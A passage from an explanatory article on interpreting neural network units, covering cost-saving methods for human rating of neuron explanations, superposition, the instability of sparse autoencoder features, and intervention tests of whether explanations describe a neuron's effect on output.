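where *ā* is the neuron's activation on a picture and *c̄* is the picture's label (1 if it contains a lizard, 0 if not). Both are standardised, which means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. When only one picture in 1,000 contains a lizard, the standardised label of a lizard picture is about 1,000 times as large as that of any other picture. A few pictures with lizards and high activations can therefore decide most of the result, and these are the ones raters should see.

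The ideal method would draw each picture with a probability proportional to the size of this product. But the true labels are unknown until raters supply them, so the researchers use estimates from SigLIP, a model that judges how well a phrase matches a picture. The drawing probability in *Beyond Top Activations* is

q = 0.8 × q_SigLIP + 0.2 × p

Here *p* is the probability under ordinary random sampling and *q_SigLIP* is the probability calculated from SigLIP's estimates. The second term gives every picture some chance of appearing, including pictures of lizards that SigLIP missed.

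Raters now see far more lizards than a representative sample would contain. The software corrects for this by multiplying each picture's contribution by *p*/*q*. If a picture was 50 times as likely to appear as in a random sample, it counts for one-fiftieth as much. Since *q* is never less than a fifth of *p*, no picture counts for more than five times its normal weight.

The benefit of guided sampling depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* reports simulations with 180 pictures and no rating errors. For the concepts SigLIP recognised almost perfectly, random sampling gave correlations that were off by 68% on average, and guided sampling reduced this to 9%. For the concepts SigLIP recognised worst, both methods were off by about 27%.

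Sampling by the neuron's activations alone, without SigLIP, also worked much better than random sampling. Researchers could use this version when no model that takes little compute to run can detect the concept.

### How much is one vote worth?

When a concept is rare, even a modest error rate can make most of a rater's "yes" votes wrong. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, the first version of the CVPR paper, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated that raters gave the wrong answer 13% of the time. Suppose a rater with this error rate looks at 1,000 pictures, 10 of which contain a lizard. The rater will say "yes" to about 9 of the 10 lizard pictures and about 129 of the other 990, so only about 6% of the "yes" votes will be right.

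Taking the average of several votes or going with the majority ignores how rare lizards are. Oikarinen and colleagues instead use Bayes' rule, which combines the votes with a prior, the probability that a picture contains the concept before anyone has voted. If *b* is the prior, *e* the error rate, and *k* raters all say "yes", the probability that the concept is really there is

b(1 − e)^k / [b(1 − e)^k + (1 − b)e^k]

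With a prior of 1% and an error rate of 13%, a single "yes" gives a probability of 0.01 × 0.87 / (0.01 × 0.87 + 0.99 × 0.13), or about 6%, as in the example. Each additional "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7, so a second raises the probability to 31% and a third to 75%.

The final version of the paper used a prior of 5%, and its estimate of the error rate was much higher, at 23%. The first estimate came from five neurons with unambiguous concepts, and the second from ten neurons. The table shows the conclusion each method would give from the same votes.

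| Votes | Average | Majority | Bayes (1% prior, 13% error) | Bayes (5% prior, 23% error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one "yes" | 100% | yes | 6% | 15% |
| two "yes" | 100% | yes | 31% | 37% |
| three "yes" | 100% | yes | 75% | 66% |
| two "yes", one "no" | 67% | yes | 6% | 15% |

In the last row, the "no" cancels one "yes", leaving the same probability as a single "yes" vote. A majority vote would still record the picture as a lizard.

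The prior does not need to be exact. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* reports that priors between 2% and 20% all worked well, probably because correlation depends on how the labels compare with each other and not on their absolute size. But a single prior for all pictures ignores useful information. If SigLIP assigns a high probability to a picture showing a lizard, a prior of 1% is far too low. The researchers' preferred method therefore uses SigLIP's estimate for each picture as the prior, which the raters' votes then raise or lower.

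The formula assumes that raters make mistakes independently and at the same rate. If a picture shows a salamander that most people would take for a lizard, three "yes" votes are hardly better evidence than one. The researchers also tried letting the error rate vary by picture, but this did slightly worse, perhaps because nine votes per picture were too few to estimate it. Votes on Neuronpedia would be less independent, because its players could all see the same earlier answers.

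Bayesian pooling reduced the number of ratings needed per picture by a factor of about 3. Together with the 13-fold saving from guided sampling, this made a study of the same accuracy about 40 times cheaper. *Beyond Top Activations* puts the cost of the main study at $2,160, compared with about $90,000 for random sampling and majority votes. These figures replace the estimate of a 150-fold saving in the paper's first version.

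### Five automated methods before human judges

The main study tested explanations of 100 random units in each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. It used five methods to explain each unit, and three raters labelled 180 pictures for each explanation. Software generated all the explanations, so the study provides evidence about how people judge explanations but not about how they write them.

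Two of the methods, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, use language models to write explanations. MAIA runs on GPT-4o this time, and Describe-and-Dissect summarises the pictures that activate the unit most. The other three methods choose from existing lists of concepts. INVERT searches ImageNet's category names for the one that best separates high activations from low ones. CLIP-Dissect compares the unit's activations with scores from CLIP, a model similar to SigLIP. Linear Explanations normally produces a weighted sum such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", but in this study it could use only one concept.

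The table gives the average correlation across the two classifiers. For the last column, every picture had the same 5% prior, so SigLIP did not affect how the votes were pooled.

| Method | SigLIP's estimates as prior | Same prior for every picture |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.213 | 0.114 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.146 | 0.098 |
| INVERT | 0.132 | 0.081 |
| MAIA | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.104 | 0.085 |

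Judges had marginally preferred MAIA's explanations to human ones on synthetic neurons, but here MAIA did worse than simply choosing a category name. *Beyond Top Activations* gives two reasons why both language model methods did poorly. The methods focus on the highest activations, which makes their explanations too specific, and the quality of their explanations varies more from unit to unit. For one unit, MAIA wrote the best explanation of all, "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", but for some others it wrote "Undetermined Selectivity", which gives raters nothing to look for.

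Linear Explanations' lead may be inflated. The method uses SigLIP to choose its concepts, and the preferred way of pooling votes uses a SigLIP model for its prior, so the two are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Linear Explanations came first under every pooling method, but without the SigLIP prior its lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant for either classifier.

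Linear Explanations also did well on a test without raters. The researchers used each method's explanations to search ResNet-50 for units that could recognise categories from other collections of pictures. For one collection, the units found with Linear Explanations scored 0.787, compared with 0.763 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.697 for Describe-and-Dissect; guessing would score 0.5. On a collection of scenes, Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect were practically tied.

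All the average scores were low. One ResNet-50 unit activated on both trains and invertebrates, and no single phrase could describe it well. Some units in ViT-B-16 were much clearer, including one that seemed to respond only to Alpine ibex and mountain goats. A few of these had correlations above 0.5.

### When are human ratings worth paying for?

The researchers also compared human ratings with SigLIP's estimates alone. SigLIP was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per explanation, or as 100 human ratings combined with its own estimates. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* therefore recommends different methods for different budgets:

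| Ratings affordable per explanation | Approximate cost | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| fewer than 100 | under $0.40 | SigLIP alone |
| 100 to 1,000 | $0.40 to $4 | human ratings combined with SigLIP |
| more than 1,000 | over $4 | human ratings alone |

The main study had 540 ratings per explanation, and the researchers still expected their correlations to be off by about 20% on average. That much error is acceptable for comparing methods across 200 units, but it leaves much doubt about any individual explanation.

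Better raters would change these thresholds. Fleiss's kappa measures agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance would produce. In the main study it was 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B-16, although all the raters had long records of approved work. In the smaller test with ten neurons, the paid raters reached 0.40. Three of the researchers labelled pictures for the same ten neurons and reached 0.77, presumably because they took more care and knew exactly what the task required.

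Some of the disagreement between raters came from the explanations themselves. For example, nobody can reliably say whether a picture shows "Undetermined Selectivity". An explanation that careful people can't apply consistently is a poor one.

### From pictures to text

These results come from image models and might not carry over to neurons in language models. People can check 15 pictures for a lizard in 15 seconds. Reading 15 passages of 64 tokens each, around 700 words in total, would take about three minutes. At the same hourly wage, raters would earn about 60 cents per task instead of 5, and 540 ratings of one explanation would cost more than $20 before fees. Raters might also have to mark individual tokens.

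Guided sampling and Bayesian pooling should work for text in principle, with a language model in place of SigLIP, but researchers would have to measure the savings and the budgets in the table again. A good language model might be a stronger judge of text than SigLIP is of pictures, so people might need to supply even more ratings to beat it.

Expertise is also likely to matter more for text than for images. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* warns that raters without specialist knowledge may favour simple explanations over correct but more complex ones. Almost anyone can recognise a lizard, but a rater judging the Llama neuron for reinforcement learning would need to know that "off-policy" is a term from that field, and might otherwise mark a correct example as wrong.

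## Is a single neuron the right thing to describe?

Every explanation in a catalogue describes a unit chosen in advance. The developer of Residual Viewer, who was among the first to try Neuronpedia's beta version, doubted that single neurons were the right unit to explain. The first neuron the game showed them had the explanation "words related to expressing personal emotions or feelings", which didn't fit the examples at all, and they struggled to find a better one. They suspected that nobody could explain such a neuron without knowing what it reads from the residual stream and what it writes there.

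Two neurons with similar top examples can do completely different things. Suppose two neurons both activate most strongly on "Dr". One adds a vector to the residual stream that makes surnames more likely, and the other adds one that makes the end of the sentence less likely. They may also respond to different inputs, with the first activating weakly on "Professor" and the second on "etc". A volunteer who saw only the strongest examples would write the same explanation for both.

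Neel Nanda traced the game's other problem, polysemantic neurons, to superposition.

### Three concepts in two neurons

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, A and B, but the model has to represent three concepts: chess, volcanoes and tax. It could use A alone for chess, B alone for tax, and both together for volcanoes. The table's last three columns are calculated from the two neurons' values, with negative results set to zero.

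| The text is about | Neuron A | Neuron B | Chess: A − 8 | Volcanoes: 0.7A + 0.7B − 8 | Tax: B − 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chess | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| volcanoes | 7 | 7 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| tax | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| chess and tax | 10 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

Neither neuron has a simple description, because A responds to chess or volcanoes and B to tax or volcanoes. Volcanoes raise A's activation only to 7, less than chess does, so A's top-activating examples would all be about chess. A volunteer would probably write "chess" and miss the volcanoes.

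The three calculated columns are features, and in the first three rows each responds to exactly one concept. An SAE's encoder does the same kind of calculation, but training has to find its weights and thresholds without being given the concepts.

The last row shows the disadvantage of storing concepts this way. A text about both chess and tax activates the volcano feature most strongly, although it doesn't mention volcanoes. But if chess and tax each come up independently in 1% of texts, only one text in 10,000 is about both. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together.

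Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) report a real case like this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, where they studied how the open model Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red". In layer 22, the word activated three polysemantic neurons, and they found no neuron for "red" itself. Learned features that each combined two to four neurons separated "red" from the neurons' other meanings. They call this evidence preliminary because it comes from a single simple prompt.

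*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) looked for over 100 concepts in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Its results suggest that many early-layer neurons activate on large collections of unrelated short phrases, and that a model represents a concept by combining a few of these neurons. The study also found a great deal of interpretable structure in individual neurons, so it doesn't support giving up on describing them altogether.

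Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one possible explanation for it. For example, two gated neurons, whose activations can be negative, could represent chess as (7, 7) and tax as (7, −7). Both neurons would respond to both concepts, even though there are as many neurons as concepts and the two patterns don't interfere. A researcher would then need to describe only two directions, each combining both neurons, rather than a larger number of units.

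### OpenAI's search for better directions

Bills and colleagues had already tried describing directions instead of neurons in their 2023 paper. Leo Gao, one of the authors, had the idea and ran the experiments. A direction here is a weighted sum of a layer's neurons, and the search adjusts the weights until the sum is easy to explain. Atkinson and Feucht describe the procedure:

1. Start with random weights.
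2. Have GPT-4 explain the direction from its activations, and have the simulator predict activations from the explanation.
3. Keep the predictions fixed and change the weights slightly, so that the direction's real activations correlate better with them.
4. Write a new explanation for the changed direction and repeat.

The third step works because the correlation is a smooth function of the weights, so the software can calculate which small change to each weight would raise the score.

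In layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, the directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. An average direction scored better than about 98.5% of the neurons.

This is a large difference, but the comparison favours the directions. OpenAI adjusted them to raise the same score it used to compare them with neurons, which it left unadjusted. Explanations that are too broad can also score well on the top-and-random mix. And a direction that is easy to explain may not be one the model uses, as with the random directions in the BERT study. The search shows that a layer contains directions with much better explanations than its typical neuron, but not how many there are or whether together they would account for what the layer does.

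### SAE features compared with neurons

Training an SAE produces a set of directions at once and doesn't use explanation scores. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, from EleutherAI, compares SAE features with neurons. The researchers ran Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B over 10 million tokens of web text. For each feature or neuron, Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation based on 40 activating passages of 32 tokens each, then scored it by fuzzing and detection.

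A neuron's activation is rarely exactly zero, while an SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers counted a neuron as active on a token only if it was among the 32 most active neurons for that token. They also tried a looser limit of 256. The table gives the median scores.

| Units described | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SAE with 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
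| Gemma, SAE with 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma, neurons in the top 32 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma, neurons in the top 256 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama, SAE on the residual stream | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama, SAE on the feed-forward layers | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama, neurons in the top 32 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama, neurons in the top 256 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Explanations assigned at random | 0.51 | 0.51 |

For Llama, the fairest comparison is with the SAE on the feed-forward layers, since that is where the neurons are. The SAE's features still did far better than the neurons, whose explanations scored barely higher than random ones.

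This is surprising, because Transluce's explanations of neurons in a version of the same Llama model had done well in simulation. The two kinds of score aren't on the same scale, but much of the contrast probably comes from the choice of passages. Transluce tested mostly passages with very high activations, while EleutherAI tested passages from the whole range.

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this more directly on Gemma 3 4B, using an automated test of how easily a unit's passages can be told apart from those of other units. When the passages came only from the top activations, neurons did about as well as learned features. When they came from the full range, the neurons' scores dropped noticeably more than the features' scores. Neurons may therefore be reasonable units for a catalogue that describes only their strongest activations, as long as its entries make this clear.

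Features aren't always clean either. One Neuronpedia user complained that a direction seemed "pretty polysemantic considering it's from OAI directions."

### Different features from the same data

If SAE features were the concepts a model uses, two SAEs trained on the same model and text should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random starting values for training.

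Features have no natural order, so feature 647 in one SAE has no connection with feature 647 in another. Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs every feature in one SAE with a different feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if its reading and writing vectors both had a similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

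Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Pythia-160M, each with about 32,000 features, shared only 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, for a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. The share of features found in only one SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. Even with nine for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

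Many of the unshared features were easy to explain. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation had a detection score of 0.865. Its closest match in the other SAE was almost unrelated. The second SAE had apparently missed this feature, and readers of a catalogue based on that SAE would not know it was missing.

Older SAEs that use ReLU were more stable than the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of features active on each token. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that over 90% of features were shared, but they used smaller ReLU SAEs. Longer training increased the overlap, and adding more features reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up a model's activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

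Larger SAEs also tend to split a general feature into several specific ones, which can leave gaps in the general one. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a feature for words that start with "L" alongside a feature for the token "lion". The general feature may stay inactive on "lion" because the specific one activates instead. The explanation "words starting with L" would then be correct for most words but wrong for "lion", and a list of the feature's top examples would not show why.

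### Features of an untrained model

A language model starts with random weights, so before training it can't have learned any concepts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes whose weights had been randomised in several ways. In many settings, explanations of the features these autoencoders found scored about as well as explanations of features from trained models.

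EleutherAI had run the reverse control, with a random SAE on a trained model, and the explanations scored only 0.55 for fuzzing and 0.54 for detection. Together, the two results suggest that training the SAE is enough to produce features with good explanations, even if the model is untrained.

This is possible because the text contains patterns. Even a random network turns the token "cat" into a different vector from "dog", so an SAE can probably learn a feature for "cat" when the model has learned nothing about cats. Heap and colleagues recommend using random models as a routine baseline and measuring how abstract the features are. A feature for plot summaries, such as the one a Neuronpedia player liked, would be better evidence of what the model has learned than a feature for "cat", which would be weak evidence.

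The result weakens the main argument for features in EleutherAI's comparison. The features' higher scores still mean that people can describe them more accurately than neurons, but they don't show that the descriptions are about something the model learned.

### Do features help with practical tasks?

Units can also be compared by how well they detect whether a text has a certain property. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which SAE features did no better than logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. They extended the comparison to neurons and eight transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input, instead of reconstructing the same activations. Neurons matched or beat the transcoder in every model.

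Shabalin and Piotrowski also found a reason to be careful with such tests. They looked for units that could detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best neurons had an average score of 0.988, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But the example that activated each of these neurons most strongly almost never contained the phrase. For transcoder features, the strongest example contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases. The neurons detected the phrases well on the test data, but didn't represent them in a way that a short explanation could describe.

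The second result is probably more relevant to a catalogue, because a visitor who looks up a two-word phrase wants a page whose examples contain it. A researcher who wants a classifier doesn't need explanations and can train one on labelled examples.

### The case for neurons

Neurons have the advantage of being parts of the model itself. A feature exists only after someone has trained an SAE, and whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct is left unexplained, although the model may depend on it. Arora and colleagues at Transluce and Stanford add that features are hard to follow during a model's training because tracking them takes extra computation.

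Arora and colleagues also argue that earlier comparisons underrated neurons. Researchers tracing a circuit, the small set of units behind a particular behaviour, have often used a feed-forward layer's output as the neuron baseline, but that output already combines the contributions of all the layer's neurons. When they used the activations before this step instead, Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times fewer units. A better method for estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with SAE features.

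Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers chose the neurons with the most influence on this preference, then replaced the activations of all other neurons with their averages. Faithfulness measures how much of the preference remains:

faithfulness = (preference with the chosen neurons − preference with none) / (preference of the full model − preference with none)

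If the full model gave "have" a logit 4 points higher than "has", and that lead was 3.8 with the chosen neurons alone and zero with every neuron set to its average, faithfulness would be 0.95. In the test, about 200 neurons were enough for an almost perfect score. Setting only those neurons to their averages removed nearly all of the model's preference for one verb form over the other.

This shows that a few neurons can account for a behaviour, but not that each of them has a clear meaning. The sentences also followed four simple templates. A second case better shows how useful explanations are. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 influential neurons and looked up their explanations in Transluce's catalogue. They then picked out 23 with particularly meaningful explanations, which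 fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

The explanations in these groups were often only roughly right. One neuron in the "Dallas" group was mainly about Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group had the explanation "words ending in 'un'". A person had to recognise how they fitted together, and the interpretation left out the other 234 neurons. Arora and colleagues accept that such circuits still contain too many neurons for people to interpret easily, and say the field needs better explanations and ways to group neurons.

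### Features that turn out to be neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski followed up this work in October 2026 by asking what transcoders add to neurons. They compared the weights of each transcoder feature with those of every neuron in the same layer. They called a feature a neuron feature if its reading and writing vectors both closely matched those of the same neuron.

In later layers, neuron features were a minority of features but accounted for a large share of all activations, often more than half. In the Gemma 3 models, their share of activations in late layers ranged from 57.9% in the smallest model to 82.8% in the largest. Early layers often had hardly any neuron features, which agrees with older evidence that early neurons are especially polysemantic.

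Shabalin and Piotrowski also repeated the test with different random starts. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 reappeared in a second transcoder, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared, and roughly half of those were neuron features. Making the transcoder 30 times larger therefore only slightly more than doubled the number of stable features. The layer has 20,480 neurons if each sign of a neuron counts separately.

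Neurons also worked better than a transcoder as a replacement for the layer. The researchers kept only the most active neurons on each token and trained a simple correction to the layer's output. This changed the model's predictions less than the transcoder did, although the transcoder reconstructed the layer's output more accurately. Apparently, some of what the transcoder had learned did not affect the model's behaviour.

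These results support Arora and colleagues, but not on every point. Neurons missed the two-word phrases, "red" needed a combination of neurons, and some transcoders gave more complete circuits than neurons did. The study covered only base models, which have had no training as chatbots, and used no human raters. It also did not examine SAEs on the residual stream, such as the ones Bloom trained for GPT-2 Small. Features from these SAEs combine information from many layers, so there is no reason to expect most of them to match a single neuron.

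Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argued that neither neurons nor directions are the right basic unit, because directions can't describe how a network uses its nonlinear steps.

### What this means for a catalogue

An explanation of a neuron depends only on the model. Anyone who downloads GPT-2 Small in ten years will find the same neuron 2478 in layer 6, and any correct explanation of it will still be correct. An explanation of a feature also depends on a particular SAE. If researchers replaced that SAE with another and the overlap was as low as for Llama 3 8B, about 70% of the explained features would have no close counterpart in the new SAE. The catalogue's maintainers could match the other 30% by comparing weights and transfer their explanations.

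Documenting features would also take many more pages than documenting neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons in 32 layers. An SAE with 262,000 features for every layer would add about 8.4 million pages, and some of them would be nearly empty. In one of the SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, EleutherAI found that 15% of the features in a layer never activated in 10 million tokens when the model processed the text in short pieces. At that rate, an SAE with 131,000 features would have almost 20,000 pages without examples.

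A site with pages for both neurons and features could connect them. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, 93% of neurons had at least one matching feature once the transcoder was large enough. The features activated about a third as often as their neurons, usually on some of the same text. A neuron's page could therefore link to the explanations of its matching features, which would describe part of what the neuron does. A concept like "red" would need its own page listing all three neurons, because an explanation on one neuron's page couldn't show how they work together.

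When Neuronpedia turned to features, it could not simply reuse the explanations players had written for layer 6 neurons, because those neurons might not match any feature.

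## Does a correct description show what the neuron does to the model's output?

Most explanations in catalogues of neurons or features describe only the text that activates the neuron or feature. In 2023, OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. Such a neuron might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or add one to a running count of sentences. "Full stops" would be a correct explanation in both cases and would get the same simulation score.

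### Three claims about a neuron

A reader can take the explanation "small changes" to mean three different things:

- the neuron responds to small changes, so its activation is high when the text mentions one;
- the neuron carries information about small changes, so someone who saw only the activation could tell whether the text mentions one;
- the model uses the neuron when it deals with small changes, so altering the activation would change what it writes about them.

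A neuron can activate on the text its explanation describes and also on other text. Huang and colleagues tested a neuron that GPT-4 had explained as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". They wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "negligible" and "drastic" before "impact on the economy". The neuron activated about as strongly on the big changes as on the small ones, so a reader couldn't tell from its activation which kind the text mentioned. Huang and colleagues also inspected 100 explanations of neurons that activated on text outside the explanation. In at least six cases, that text expressed the opposite of the explained concept.

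The second claim can be true without the third, because later layers may not use the information. To find out, a researcher has to intervene, for example by setting the full-stop neuron's activation to zero at a full stop and letting the model continue. If the next word lost its capital letter, the first theory would look right. If the capital stayed but the model began to miscount sentences, the second theory would look right. If nothing changed, either the model doesn't use the neuron or other neurons do the same job.

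### OpenAI's ablation score

Bills and colleagues included an intervention in one of their two ways of scoring explanations. As in simulation scoring, a simulator predicts the neuron's activations from the explanation. The software then runs the subject model with these predictions in place of the real activations and measures how much the output changes. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula:

score = 1 − E[JSD(m(x, n = s(x)), m(x))] / E[JSD(m(x, n = μ), m(x))]

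The terms are:

- m(x) is the model's normal output on text *x*, which is a probability for every possible next token at each position;
- m(x, n = s(x)) is the output when the simulator's predictions, s(x), replace the activations of neuron *n*;
- m(x, n = μ) is the output when the neuron's average activation, μ, replaces its activation at every token;
- JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are (0 if they are identical), averaged over token positions;
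- E is the average over texts.

The fraction is the average change the predictions cause in the model's output, divided by the average change caused by a constant that contains no information about the text. If the constant changes the output by 0.010 and the predictions change it by 0.004, the score is 1 − 0.4, or 0.6. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions score below 0 if they change the output more than the constant does.

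Unlike a correlation, this score gives more weight to mistakes that affect the output. But it takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy. The score is also unreliable for neurons that barely affect the output, because it is then a ratio of two tiny numbers.

Even a perfect ablation score would show only that the explanation predicts the full-stop neuron's activations well enough to preserve the neuron's effect, but the explanation still wouldn't describe that effect. If the simulator predicts a high activation at every full stop, the model behaves as usual whether the neuron controls capitals or counts sentences.

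### Copying a neuron's value into another prompt

Huang and colleagues devised a more direct test of whether a model uses a neuron for the concept in its explanation. They illustrate it with the prompt "The year after Y is", where Y is a year, and a neuron explained as "years":

1. The model reads "The year after 2000 is", and the researcher saves the neuron's activation.
2. The model reads "The year after 2023 is", but the researcher replaces the neuron's activation with the saved one.
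3. If the neuron carries the year to the part of the model that works out the answer, the model should now write 2001. If it still writes 2024, the neuron doesn't play this role in this task.

The experiments used GPT-2 XL and explanations from OpenAI's catalogue. Huang and colleagues chose six concepts that together covered about 80,000 explanations, or 27% of the catalogue. They wrote two tasks for each concept because neurons with the same explanation can have different functions. For example, one "numbers" neuron might detect a number and another might compare two numbers.

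| Concept | Share of explanations | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | convert miles to kilometres; say which of two dates is later |
| Verbs | 9% | put a verb in the past tense; tell whether a verb takes an object |
| Locations | 4% | name a country's capital; name the city where a landmark is |
| Names of people | 1% | choose "he" or "she"; name the office a politician held |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | choose the right tense; name the next day of the week |
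| Plurals | 0.1% | make a verb agree with its subject; choose a matching pronoun |

They used only prompts that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly, and paired them at random to get 256 pairs per task. A single neuron was unlikely to change the model's answer, so they copied the values of many neurons at once from one prompt to the other, from 1% to 100% of a layer. They chose the neurons at random, by how confidently GPT-4 had explained them as being about the concept, or by how closely their activations followed the concept's tokens in the test prompts. They then measured the share of pairs in which the model's answer followed the copied values.

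On most tasks, the neurons chosen through GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as random ones. Explanations about numbers did better than chance, but correlation was by far the best method on every task. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation (1,280 neurons in GPT-2 XL) accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. In the middle and later layers, neurons affected the answers only when the researchers swapped several consecutive layers together. They found no task in which swapping one neuron changed the model's behaviour.

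The test can miss neurons that the model relies on, because the two prompts in each pair contained different examples of the same concept, such as two different numbers. A neuron that activated equally on all numbers would have the same value in both prompts, so copying that value from one to the other would change nothing, even if the model used the neuron to recognise that a number was present. This can't explain why correlation did so much better than GPT-4's explanations, since both methods looked for neurons that respond to the concept in general. Correlation did, however, have the advantage of using the test prompts themselves.

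The same researchers' audit found that the catalogue's explanations were often wrong about which inputs the neurons respond to, so their failure here doesn't show how well correct explanations would do. The neurons chosen by correlation are better evidence, because they did respond to the concept. Large groups of them affected the output, so an accurate catalogue could help a researcher find a set of neurons worth testing, though it wouldn't show what any one of them does.

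### Choosing the intervention and the control

A negative result can also come from the way a researcher changes the activations. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) tried to switch off groups of neurons associated with particular languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, setting their activations to 0 did not have the required effect, but setting them to −1 did. Mistral-Nemo needed −2.5, and no value between 0 and −2 worked. Someone who had tried only 0 might have concluded that the neurons didn't matter.

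Stronger interventions may disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the neuron's normal role. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) therefore compared each intervention with a random one, using a test of English grammar. Removing selected parts of the model's hidden states (the vectors that each layer passes on) lowered its accuracy, but removing random parts lowered it by almost the same amount, so the drop was not evidence that the selected parts were special. Removing random units inside the attention and feed-forward parts lowered accuracy by less than 1%, so a large drop from removing selected units there would have been stronger evidence.

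Researchers can also look for neurons that are enough to keep an answer the same. *WASD* (2026) fixes a set of neurons at the values they had on one prompt, then varies the prompt and measures the share of variations that leave the output unchanged. If that share reaches a chosen threshold, such as 90%, the set counts as a sufficient condition for the output. This doesn't show that the neurons are necessary, since a different set might also be enough.

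### Describing the output side

A catalogue could describe a unit's effect on the output as well as its inputs. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that activates mainly in passages about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it makes the model write about war. Neither observation describes the feature completely, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

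They tested two ways of writing output-based descriptions. The first, VocabProj, converts the unit's output vector directly into logits, as Neuronpedia does for its lists of raised and lowered tokens. GPT-4o mini then describes the most affected tokens. The second, TokenChange, sets the unit to a high activation while the model reads 32 random texts, and records which tokens' logits change most. VocabProj takes a single matrix multiplication, whereas finding top-activating examples requires running the model over a large text collection.

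Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these descriptions with ordinary ones based on activating examples. They used SAE features from three models and 2,560 neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and each description had to pass two tests:

- In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five neutral ones. The description passed if the first five activated the unit more on average.
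- In the output test, the subject model continued openings such as "I think" with the unit amplified, then with each of two random units amplified instead. A judge model read the three sets of text and had to pick the one that matched the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

Ordinary descriptions did better than output-based ones on the input test and worse on the output test, often by a wide margin. Even Transluce's neuron explanations, each chosen from several attempts for having the highest simulation score, fit this pattern, with the highest results on the input test but not on the output test. For most kinds of unit, combining all three sources gave better results on both tests than any single source.

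However, the output test was hard for every method. For units in the feed-forward layers, the judge picked the right text only about 45% to 50% of the time even with the best descriptions, compared with about 66% for features of the residual stream. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that feed-forward units are harder to steer with because each feed-forward layer changes the stream only gradually. VocabProj also did worse in early layers, presumably because later layers transform what an early unit adds to the stream before it reaches the output.

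The researchers compared input-based and output-based descriptions of 100 SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar in 41% of cases, and in 23% the output-based one was a more general version of the input-based one. In another 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, like business and war. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. Even for these features, which are not neurons, the input-based description often left out something important about the effect.

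In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, EleutherAI's researchers found a feature that makes Gemma 2 9B write words related to reputation. It has no simple description in terms of inputs, because it activates wherever such words are likely to come next, and those passages may have nothing obvious in common. A volunteer who saw only the example texts would probably have given up or invented a theme.

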